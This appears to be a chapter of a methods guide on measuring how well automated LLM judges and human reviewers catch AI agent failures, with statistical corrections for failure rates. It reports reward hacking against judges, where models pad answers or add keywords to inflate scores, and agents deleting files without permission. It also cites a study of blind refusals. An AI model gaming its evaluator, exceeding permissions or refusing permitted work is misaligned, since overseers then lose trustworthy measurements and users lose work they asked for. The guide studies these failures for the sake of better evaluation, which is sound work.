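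The mammography experiment shows that inserted cases can be concealed in routine practice. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case as out of place, and the researchers revealed a case only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. Evans and colleagues suggested using the same method for regular quality checks, although they found it laborious to set up.

The main drawback of hiding the judge's notes on transcripts is that reviewers lose help in finding the suspicious step. If the notes cut reading time from 20 minutes to 10 per transcript, hiding them for all 650 flagged transcripts adds about 108 hours of work. Mixing only 100 of the flagged transcripts with the 500 unrecalled ones would add about 17 hours, and reviewers could read the other 550 with the notes. But the evaluator should then use only the blind verdicts to estimate the judge's accuracy.

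Reviewers can also record a verdict before seeing the judge's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which deciding first reduced people's over-reliance on AI recommendations. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes labelling text in this order, with an expert reviewing the cases where people and the model disagreed. The model had correctly identified some examples that the annotators missed. An evaluator could use the first verdicts to measure the judge and the revised ones to find more failures.

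Blinded reviews still need second readings. Reviewers who expect 14% of transcripts to be failures may classify more of the doubtful ones as failures than reviewers who expect almost none. If this lowers their specificity by one percentage point, the estimate of missed failures rises by 93.

### When experts disagree about what a failure is

Reviewers sometimes still disagree after reading a case carefully. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a folder, and the agent deletes some old drafts. The log shows whether it deleted them, but experts may disagree about whether the request permitted the deletion. Asking more experts would show how common each view is, but not which is correct. The methods that Walter and Irwig review can estimate reviewers' error rates from their verdicts, but they assume that every case has a true label, so here they would count a minority opinion as an error.

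Repeated readings help distinguish slips from different standards. The evaluator can give reviewers some of the same transcripts again a few months later, as Yerushalmy did with X-rays. Reviewers who contradict themselves are making slips or find the case borderline. Reviewers who are each consistent but disagree with one another are probably applying different definitions.

A more precise definition may settle which label is correct. For example, the evaluator could decide that deleting a file always requires explicit permission. Each transcript then has a single correct label, but only under that rule, so the evaluator should publish the rule with the results.

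If experts cannot agree on a rule, the evaluator can report results under several definitions. Yerushalmy wrote that the line between positive and negative must "of necessity, be arbitrary". His count of positive people depended heavily on where he drew it:

| Positive readings required, out of 20 | People counted as positive |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 262 |
| At least 6 | 91 |
| At least 11 | 62 |
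| All 20 | 21 |

His comparison of the X-ray formats depended much less on how many positive readings he required. Among the 62 people with at least 11 positive readings, each of the three alternative formats produced 259 positive readings, and the standard film produced 250. The formats were also about equal when he required only six. He could therefore conclude that they were equally good at finding disease without knowing exactly how many people had signs of it.

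The same approach works for transcripts if the evaluator applies each definition to both the flagged and the unrecalled ones. Suppose five reviewers have corrected their slips and still disagree:

| Reviewers who must call it a failure | Flagged failures | Failures in the sample of 500 | Estimated missed failures | Judge's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 110 | 1 | 19 | 85% |
| At least three | 160 | 2 | 37 | 81% |
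| At least one | 260 | 8 | 150 | 63% |

Reporting only the majority verdict would hide how much worse the judge does on contested failures. These sensitivities also have wide margins of error because each depends on between one and eight sampled failures. An evaluator choosing between two judges should check whether the same judge does better under every definition. If not, the choice depends on which contested cases the evaluator wants to catch.

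## What automated judges catch and miss

The judge in the running example catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of sound transcripts. Real judges vary widely around these figures, and the same judge can be good at finding one kind of failure and little better than chance at finding another.

### From output to reviewer

An evaluator first decides whether one case is a single answer, a whole transcript, or a task together with the tests that grade it. The choice limits what the first pass can find. If the first pass checks each message separately, it may miss that an agent promised a refund in one message and denied it in another.

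The first pass can be a set of fixed rules, a trained classifier or a language model with written criteria. A rule that searches logs for delete commands takes almost no compute, but it finds only what its author anticipated. A language model can apply broader criteria, such as whether the agent had permission, and usually gives a verdict, a grade or a confidence rating. These ratings can be too coarse to rank cases. In *trajectory-judge*, a 2026 test of judges on agents' runs, one judge used only four confidence values and gave 0.90 in 89% of cases. An evaluator with time to read half of those cases would have to choose them almost at random.

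Routing rules then determine which cases reach a person. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, describes the rules of PSA-Eval, a system for evaluating a digital receptionist in the lobby of a financial institution. The receptionist answers in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. A judge grades each answer from 0 to 3 on eight criteria, for a total out of 24, and also gives it a risk label. In a pilot with 27 questions, each asked in all three languages, the rules would have recalled 16 of the 81 answers:

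| Reason for recall | Answers recalled |
|---|---|
| Total score below 20 | 4 |
| Risk label other than "excellent" | 1 |
| Scores for the three language versions differ by 3 points or more | 15 (five questions) |
| Any of these | 16 |

Three of the four answers that scored below 20 had the label "excellent", including the two lowest, so a team that relied on the label would have recalled only one of them. The comparison between languages recalls the most answers, but it cannot detect a question that the receptionist answers equally badly in all three. It would have missed one of the four low scores, because the other two versions of that answer scored only a point or two higher.

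Meng had not yet finished the strict human review, so the pilot shows how the rules work but not how many of the 16 answers, or of the other 65, were real failures.

### What the judge can see

One of PSA-Eval's eight criteria was consistency across languages. The judge gave all 81 answers full marks for it, although total scores differed between languages for 14 of the 27 questions. The judge had graded each answer separately, without access to the other two language versions.

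*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measures how much worse judges perform when they lack the material an answer depends on. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replies that the passages it retrieved do not give the cost. A judge that read only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

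Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on a benchmark of claims with known labels. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 0.5) was 0.565–0.587 without the source documents and 0.775–0.795 with them.

Judges kept 98% of their sensitivity when given only the most relevant 11% of the source. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered sensitivity by 2 to 5 percentage points. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary did more harm, removing 82% of the precision that judges had gained from seeing the article. Kumar and colleagues work for a company. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they fixed in advance and tested met their numerical targets, so their measurements deserve more weight than the theory behind those predictions.

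Even a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.8 would be poor for a first pass when failures are rare. The judge in the running example has a balanced accuracy of 0.875. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 would catch the same 160 failures, but reviewers would have to read 1,960 sound transcripts instead of 490.

For agents, the missing material is often the steps that led to the result. In *trajectory-judge*, a judge that assessed only the outcome wrongly flagged 33% of clean runs (95% confidence interval 24–43%). Two other judges examined the steps. The one using a larger model flagged no clean runs, while the one using a smaller model flagged all of them. The smaller model's judge still had perfect sensitivity, because that measure does not count false alarms.

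### Failures that leave nothing to point at

Some failures are omissions, such as when an agent deletes a file without asking permission. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice omissions in clinical notes that AI systems draft from recordings of consultations. The judge compares each note with the transcript.

The researchers corrected notes for 112 consultations and then made flawed copies, each with a single planted error. In 293 copies they removed a fact, and in 202 they added or altered one. They first gave judges both versions of a note to score. Across eight designs, the judges scored the flawed copy lower 79–94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when it lacked one (counting ties as half). In practice, a judge has only one version. Its ability to flag notes with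 omissions then looked like this:

| Judge design | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scores accuracy and completeness, average of eight attempts | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Gives one yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Scores accuracy and completeness, different model family | 19–21% | 1–4% |
| Lists the facts in the transcript, then checks each in a separate call | 24.6% | 2.7% |
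| Lists and checks the facts within one call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first two designs flag clean notes almost as often as flawed ones, and no recall threshold can fix that. Rewording the instructions, taking a vote and automatically optimising the prompt changed how many notes the judges flagged, but hardly improved their ability to tell flawed notes from clean ones.

Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no passage to examine. Listing the facts first lets the judge check whether each one is present, a task judges do better. The last design also had a reasoning budget, which the first two lacked, so the list may not explain all of its advantage. Even this design missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. Neither fact-listing design reliably detected the loss of a fact that the note also stated elsewhere.

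These errors were planted, and the judges' thresholds did not transfer to notes from real products. Fox and colleagues also run their own commercial judge, though it too did poorly on omissions. People may not find omissions harder to catch than factual mistakes. In a study Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, with similar rates for both types.

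An evaluator of agents could apply the same remedy by listing the steps each task requires and having the judge check for each one. If the best design performed as well on transcripts as on notes, and all 200 failures were omissions, it would catch about 74 of them and flag about 610 sound transcripts. That is less than half the failures caught in the running example, and it would require more reading.

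Failures that span a long conversation may be similarly hard to detect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a judge's results with human review of transaction agents in production and found that the judge caught one in five defects. The paper distinguishes defects visible within one turn from those that depend on information carried across turns. An evaluator who tests a judge only on single answers will not measure how well it detects the second kind.

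### Accuracy figures that hide the misses

Judges can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's grades with people's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and found that they agreed on 88% of answers. The judge rejected 97% of the answers that people considered wrong, but also 15% of those they accepted, often because a correct answer wasn't specific enough. Most of its rejections were still justified, because about 28% of the answers were wrong. If only 2% of 10,000 transcripts were failures, a judge with the same error rates would catch 194 of the 200 failures but wrongly flag about 1,470 sound transcripts.

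Many tests of judges use an even higher share of failures. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 models, including GPT-4o, on 534 items, roughly half of them failures. The larger models had to reach an F1 score above 0.9 to stay in the study. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of sound cases has an F1 score of 0.9 on a balanced set. On the 10,000 transcripts, the same judge would flag 180 failures and 980 sound transcripts, and its F1 score would fall to 0.26.

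A high accuracy figure can also describe only the flagged cases. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help evading rules, most of which were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. GPT-5.4 classified the responses, and two people checked 200 of its classifications. The judge agreed closely with both reviewers on whether a response helped, deflected or refused, with kappa scores of 0.89 and 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a score of 1 is perfect.

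The judge also assessed whether the response considered the reason for breaking the rule and whether it cited a harm unrelated to the rule. These questions were harder, and kappa was only 0.50–0.59 because the judge answered yes too often. When it answered no, its answer matched the reviewers' consensus 96% of the time on the first question and 100% on the second.

The 96–100% figures measure how often the judge's "no" is right, not how well it recognises refusals. Pattison and colleagues were looking for "blind" refusals, where the answer to both questions is no. A "no" from the judge therefore flags a response, and these flags are usually right. The figures don't show how many blind refusals the judge missed by wrongly answering yes, and Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that their study may understate the rate of blind refusal.

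### Checking only what had already failed

The same problem can arise when one AI model checks another's verdicts. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) studied translations of textbook mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean can confirm that a translation is well formed, but not that it means the same as the original. Two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, therefore graded every translation that passed Lean's check. The researchers accepted a translation only if both gave it at least 9 out of 10.

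Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol carried out a further review to find out how many rejections were justified. In a test on 69 translations that people had also assessed, this review identified 47 of the 57 that people considered unfaithful to the original (82%).

But GPT-5.2 had already rejected all 69, so the 82% measures only how often the review confirms errors that GPT-5.2 has caught. The rate could be lower for errors that GPT-5.2 passed, which may be harder for other models to notice too. Zhang and colleagues appropriately use the figure only to interpret rejections. Treating it as the review's general sensitivity would be verification bias.

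Other parts of the study do cover accepted translations. For the researchers' own translation agent, the judges accepted 131 translations and rejected 67 that had passed Lean's check. Three people examined all 67 rejections and confirmed 54 as errors. An expert examined a random 70 of the accepted translations and found three errors, which implies about six among all 131. The judges therefore caught about 54 of 60 errors, a sensitivity of 90%, with a range of roughly 78% to 96% because the expert checked only a sample.

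For another system, Aristotle, people examined both accepted and rejected translations from a random sample. The judges had accepted 46 translations, including two unfaithful ones, and rejected seven that passed Lean's check, including four unfaithful ones. In both audits about 96% of the accepted translations were correct, but the judges caught only four of Aristotle's six unfaithful translations. The sample is too small to show that sensitivity was lower for Aristotle, but a high share of correct translations among those accepted does not guarantee that the judges caught most of the errors.

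### The SWE-bench audits

Evaluators can also screen the tests themselves. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each with automated tests that check whether a model's solution works. Here the cases are the problems, and a failure is a problem with a flawed description or flawed tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

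The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. Nobody audited the other 362 problems, so the flaw rate for the whole set is at least 16.4%. Applying 59.4% to all 500 would almost certainly overstate it, because problems whose tests reject correct solutions were more likely to be among the 138 audited.

Selecting problems that a model often fails also misses some flaws. If a test is too lenient, models pass it with incomplete solutions, and the problem looks easy. A model that saw the official solution in training can also pass a test that would be unfair to others. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem did not mention, and the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes.

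The selection did suit OpenAI's question, whether models still failed these problems because of their own limits or because of flaws in the benchmark. To estimate the flaw rate of the whole set, the engineers would also have needed a random sample of the other 362 problems. If a sample of 60 had contained no flawed problems, OpenAI could have concluded with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the 362 were flawed.

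OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the tasks' instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken. Investigator agents and a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 of them broken. A separate human review, with five software engineers per task, identified 249 broken tasks. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

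This is a broader first pass than selecting problems by how often a model fails, because it can also find tests that are too lenient. However, OpenAI describes no review of the 445 unflagged tasks. Its percentages divide the broken tasks found among the 286 by all 731, which assumes that none of the others are broken. Using the engineers' count, the results would change as follows if some were:

| Share of unflagged tasks that are broken | Share of the whole benchmark that is broken | Filter's sensitivity |
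|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 100% |
| 5% | 37% | 92% |
| 10% | 40% | 85% |
| 20% | 46% | 74% |

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, gives a rough outside check. Its author claims to have audited the whole set and found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. That definition leaves out lenient tests. Without the tasks flawed mainly by lenient tests, OpenAI's two counts fall to about 23% and 25% of the benchmark. The similarity suggests that the filter missed few unsolvable tasks, but the post is one person's unverified claim.

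### New models fail in other ways

A judge's measured sensitivity applies to the outputs it was measured on. In an earlier example, the judge caught 152 of 160 blatant failures and 8 of 40 subtle ones, or 80% overall. Suppose a new version of the agent also fails 200 times, but with 40 blatant failures and 160 subtle ones. At the same rates, the judge would catch 38 of the blatant failures and 32 of the subtle ones, so its sensitivity would fall to 35%.

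Judges can also get worse at recognising the same kind of failure when the model being judged changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges validated on one model's outputs were less accurate on other models' outputs, partly because of differences in wording. Accuracy also varied with the type of harmful content. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), judges trained on weaker models' answers lost accuracy on stronger models' answers. Judges trained on stronger models' answers also lost some accuracy on weaker models' answers, but the loss was smaller on one of the main datasets. Evaluators are usually in the first situation because they use an existing judge on a newer and stronger model.

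A judge that stays the same can also become less useful as models improve. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to grade translations by two models released after it, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that had passed Lean's check, but the further review classified only four of them (7%) as real errors. For six of seven older systems, 71–100% of GPT-5.2's rejections were real errors.

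Most of this change could come from unfaithful translations becoming rarer, which lowers positive predictive value. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, that value drops from 79% when 30% of translations are unfaithful to 8% when 1% are. GPT-5.2 also rejected correct translations that used unusual forms, and once gave grades of 10 and 2 to essentially identical translations. Its sensitivity on the newer models is unknown because nobody reviewed the translations it accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected.

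### Training against the judge

Developers often use a judge's findings to improve the agent, which makes the remaining failures harder for that judge to find. Suppose the developer of the agent in the running example trains it to avoid the failures the judge flags, and this eliminates 90% of the 160 flagged failures but none of the 40 missed ones. The next 10,000 transcripts would contain 56 failures, of which the judge would flag 16, so its sensitivity would drop from 80% to 29%. Flagged failures would fall by 90%, but total failures by only 72%.

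The same happens if people repair the flagged failures by hand. PSA-Eval, for example, keeps confirmed failures for retesting, and Meng recommends closing a case only after it has passed three consecutive rounds. Retesting shows whether a known failure has returned, but it cannot reveal one that the judge and reviewers never identified.

In the worked example, training leaves the missed failures in place, but it can also create new ones if the judge rewards the wrong things. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Training can raise the score by improving quality or by exploiting bias, for instance by making answers longer when the judge favours length. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models misled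 the judge by writing lengthy evaluations of their own answers.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect when a model is exploiting its training judge. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. A constant bias in either judge could explain a gap between the scores, but not movement in opposite directions. The method can miss a bias that both judges share, because training could then raise both scores without improving the responses.

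An optimiser can exploit a judge by changing only the prompt, not the model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote an agent's prompt to improve its scores. The judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so the optimiser had the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The scores rose although the passage added nothing useful.

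Acting on a poor judge's feedback can also make the outputs worse. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a model revised its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions. The share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told it to revise without any feedback, the share rose to 87%.

A judge can also be overfitted to the cases used to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose developers adjusted it until it matched human labels on 12 of 15 software projects (80%). On the full set of 54 projects, it matched on only 28 (51.9%). If its verdicts on the original 15 stayed the same, it matched on only 16 of the other 39. An evaluator should therefore measure a judge on cases not used to tune it.

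### Why more judges may not help

Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, a common formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. In many of these shared errors, the judges reported a contradiction that was not there.

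In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Judges still shared some errors when they used different model families, prompt styles or training seeds. Asking the same judge repeatedly may help even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated votes added little when errors were correlated, and that upgrading a judge often brought no reliable improvement. Of the upgrades they tested between neighbouring sizes or releases, only moving from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a 4-billion-parameter one gave a robust gain.

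The Lean study shows that a second judge can add little. GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations across all the systems tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted 1,309 of them, so requiring both judges to agree blocked only 17 that GPT-5.2 alone would have passed.

A judge may also share errors with the agent it assesses, since both are language models. If an agent misreads "clean up this folder" as permission to delete old drafts, a judge might misread it the same way and pass the transcript. The studies of judge panels did not measure this, but if it happens, adding judges would be an especially poor way to find such failures. A judge could therefore miss more failures from a new agent built on the same model as the judge than from an older agent built on a different one, even if both agents fail equally often.

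## Estimating a model's failure rate from judge scores and human labels

An evaluator who has to restore deleted files needs to know which transcripts are failures, while one who has to report how often the agent fails needs only the rate, so they should read different transcripts. Reading the 650 flagged transcripts turns up 160 failures, but shows only that the agent fails in at least 1.6% of runs. A random sample of 650 transcripts contains about 13 failures, but from it the evaluator can estimate the rate at 2%, with a standard error of half a percentage point.

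Many evaluations report the share of cases that the judge flags, without any human review. In the example that share is 6.5%, more than three times the true failure rate. The judge's verdicts are still useful because they cover all 10,000 transcripts, and several statistical methods combine them with a smaller number of human labels to estimate the failure rate.

### Correcting the share that the judge flags

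The judge flags some failures correctly and some sound transcripts by mistake. Writing π for the failure rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity,

flagged share = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (flagged share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, the estimated failure rate is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%, which matches the true rate.

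The denominator is Youden's J, a measure of how well a test separates failures from sound cases. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. With a J of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 5%, the flagged share is 5% plus three-quarters of the failure rate. Halving the failure rate from 4% to 2% therefore lowers the flagged share only from 8% to 6.5%.

The correction works well when the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, but the evaluator usually has to estimate them from a small labelled set. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound transcripts on average, it could easily flag three or seven in a set of 100, which would give an estimate of 3% or 7%.

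| Sound transcripts flagged, out of 100 | Estimated specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 96% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 95% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 94% | 0.7% |
| 7 | 93% | −0.7% |

An error in the sensitivity matters much less. Estimates of 70% and 90% would give failure rates of 2.3% and 1.8%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. With n judged cases, and a labelled set of m₁ failures and m₀ sound cases, it is

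[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

where p is the flagged share. With 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled sound transcripts, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, which is more than the failure rate itself. Nearly all of it comes from the specificity term. Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the labels unevenly, and their rule would assign about 175 of the 200 to sound transcripts. That lowers the standard error only to 2.2 points.

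Reducing it to half a point would take about 6,200 labelled sound transcripts. People could get the same precision without a judge by reading about 780 randomly chosen transcripts. For failures this rare, the correction makes sense only if the evaluator can reuse the labelled set for many batches.

It can also be a poor choice when the target is common. In *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, from the job site Indeed, a language model classified about 4,000 records of job recommendations and put 56.4% of them in the category of interest. Human review of about 100 records put the model's sensitivity at 73.5% and its specificity at 77.8%. The corrected share was 66.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. If those 100 records were a random sample, the human labels alone would have given an interval about 18 points wide instead of 37.

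### When a corrected judge beats people alone

Lee and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, worked out when the correction is worth using. They compare two ways of spending a fixed number of human labels. People can label a random sample and report the share of failures, or the evaluator can use the labels to estimate the judge's error rates and then correct its verdicts on an unlimited number of cases. With many labels, the corrected judge has the lower variance if

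π(1 − π) ≥ [(1 − π) Sp(1 − Sp) + π Se(1 − Se)] / J²

The left side is the variance that each human label contributes when people work alone, and the right side is the same quantity for the corrected judge. In the example they are 0.020 and 0.088, so the corrected judge would need about 4.5 times as many labels to be equally precise. The same judge would be worth correcting if the agent failed in 12.5% to 67.5% of runs.

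When failures are rare, the judge must be very accurate, because otherwise false alarms outnumber the real failures. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half of the cases are failures, and about 98% when 2% are.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone at any win rate. The researchers note on their conference poster that stronger judges came closer and that later models may succeed. Users' votes vary with taste, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

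Judges may still be useful for estimating rates despite this result. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the labelled cases only to estimate the judge's error rates. If those cases are a random sample, the share of failures among them also estimates the failure rate, but the correction does not use this estimate.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that subtracts the judge's average error from its average score. The evaluator has people label a random sample of cases, measures the average difference between the judge's scores and their labels, and uses it to correct the judge's average on the cases people have not read.

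Suppose reviewers read 500 random transcripts from the batch and find ten failures. The judge flagged eight of those failures and 25 of the sound transcripts, for a total of 33, or 6.6% of the sample.

1. Among the other 9,500 transcripts, the judge flagged 617, or 6.5%.
2. In the sample, the judge flagged 6.6% and people found failures in 2.0%, so the judge's average error was 4.6 percentage points.
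3. The estimated failure rate is 6.5% − 4.6% = 1.9%.

The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the sample measures the judge's error directly. But a judge that raises many false alarms can make the estimate less precise than one from human labels alone. In the example, this basic method needs 2.6 times as many human labels to reach the same precision.

A refinement called PPI++ corrects this by giving the judge less weight. It starts from the human estimate and adjusts it by how much the judge's flag rate in the sample differs from its flag rate elsewhere:

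estimate = failure rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate elsewhere − flag rate in the sample)

In the example, the best λ is about 0.23. The judge flagged a slightly higher share of cases in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many failures, so the estimate moves from 2.0% to 1.98%. If the judge were useless, the best λ would be zero and the estimate would use only the human labels. With the best λ, the method is never less precise than using the human labels alone, although in practice the evaluator has to estimate λ too.

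Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even the basic method has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. For yes-or-no verdicts, they show that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any such estimate can be. Their formulas give these results for the running example when the judge has scored far more transcripts than people have labelled:

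| Method | Standard error with 500 random labels | Labels needed to match 500 used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.63 points | 500 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.33 points | about 2,260 |
| Basic prediction-powered estimate | 1.01 points | about 1,300 |
| PPI++ | 0.57 points | about 410 |

The evaluator can work out the saving beforehand. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that PPI++ reduces the number of labels by a share roughly equal to R², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For yes-or-no verdicts, the correlation follows from the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity:

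R² = (Se × π − π × p)² / [π(1 − π) × p(1 − p)]

In the example, this is 0.0147² / (0.0196 × 0.0608), or 18%. A judge that catches 80% of failures would save these shares of human labels in other conditions:

| Failure rate | Specificity of 95% | Specificity of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 49% |
| 10% | 46% | 69% |
| 20% | 56% | 71% |

When failures are rare, reducing false alarms saves far more labels than the judge's 80% sensitivity would suggest.

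Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that resembles the rest of the batch. Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if failures are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the batch. On a labelled set that is half failures, as many test sets are, the judge in the example would flag 42.5% of cases, 7.5 points too few. Prediction-powered inference would add those points to the 6.5% flagged in the batch and estimate a failure rate of 14%, seven times the true rate of 2%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 2%, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates on failures and on other cases. An evaluator with an old labelled set should therefore use Rogan-Gladen if those error rates still hold, and one who can label part of each batch should use PPI++.

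### Comparing two agents

The studies of new models found that judges' error rates often differ between the models they assess. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that these differences can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a new version of the agent fails in 3% of runs instead of 2%, but writes more reassuringly, so the judge wrongly flags only 3% of its sound transcripts instead of 5%. The judge then flags 5.3% of the new version's transcripts. Correcting this figure with the judge's error rates on the old version gives a failure rate of 0.4%, so the worse version appears five times safer.

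Fiedler found such a reversal in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Because the correction divides by J, a J of 0.09 multiplies any error by about 11. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave a result further from the truth than the judge's raw verdicts did.

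Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model, and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, evaluators cannot use one set of error rates for both models. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence that they can, since a small labelled set may not be enough to detect a difference.

Prediction-powered inference avoids the problem if people label a sample from each agent. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to pairs of translation systems given the same inputs. For each input, they calculate the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their scores from an automatic metric. The squared correlation between these differences is approximately the share of human labels that the metric saves, so a value of 0.4 means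 about 40% fewer labels. A metric with a negative correlation can also save labels, because the method reverses its scores.

Using the same inputs for both systems was generally more efficient on the six datasets tested. Two versions of an agent could likewise attempt the same tasks. A judge that measures each version's failure rate well may still be bad at detecting differences between them, so the evaluator should measure the correlation of the differences directly.

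### Choosing which transcripts people read

So far the labels have come from a random sample of the whole batch. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses a two-stage design in which people can read some kinds of transcript more often than others. The method has four steps:

1. The judge rates every case.
2. The evaluator gives each case a known probability of human review, which can depend on the judge's rating.
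3. Each case gets a prediction of the human verdict, based on the judge's rating.
4. For each case that people read, the evaluator divides the difference between the verdict and the prediction by the probability of review, and adds the result to the prediction.

The estimated failure rate is the average contribution over all cases. Suppose a transcript has a one-in-ten chance of human review, the prediction is 0.1 and the reviewer's verdict is "failure". That transcript contributes 0.1 + (1 − 0.1) × 10 = 9.1. The factor of 10 is there because the transcript also represents about nine others that nobody read.

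Statisticians call this estimator "doubly robust" because it is valid if either the predictions or the review probabilities are right. Here the evaluator sets the probabilities, so the estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, though it is less precise.

Kim's sample-size rule starts from n\*, the number of cases people would need to label if they worked without a judge. If the judge rates N cases and every case is equally likely to go to a person, the number of human labels needed is

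n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n\* − R²)

In Kim's example, n\* is 200 and R² is 0.7. People need to label 65 cases if the judge scores 2,000, and about 93 if it scores 400. Judging more cases helps less and less, because the number of human labels cannot fall below n\*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

R² has to come from a pilot study, and Kim warns that overestimating it leads to collecting too few human labels. If R² were really 0.4, those 65 labels would be equivalent to only about 106 instead of 200.

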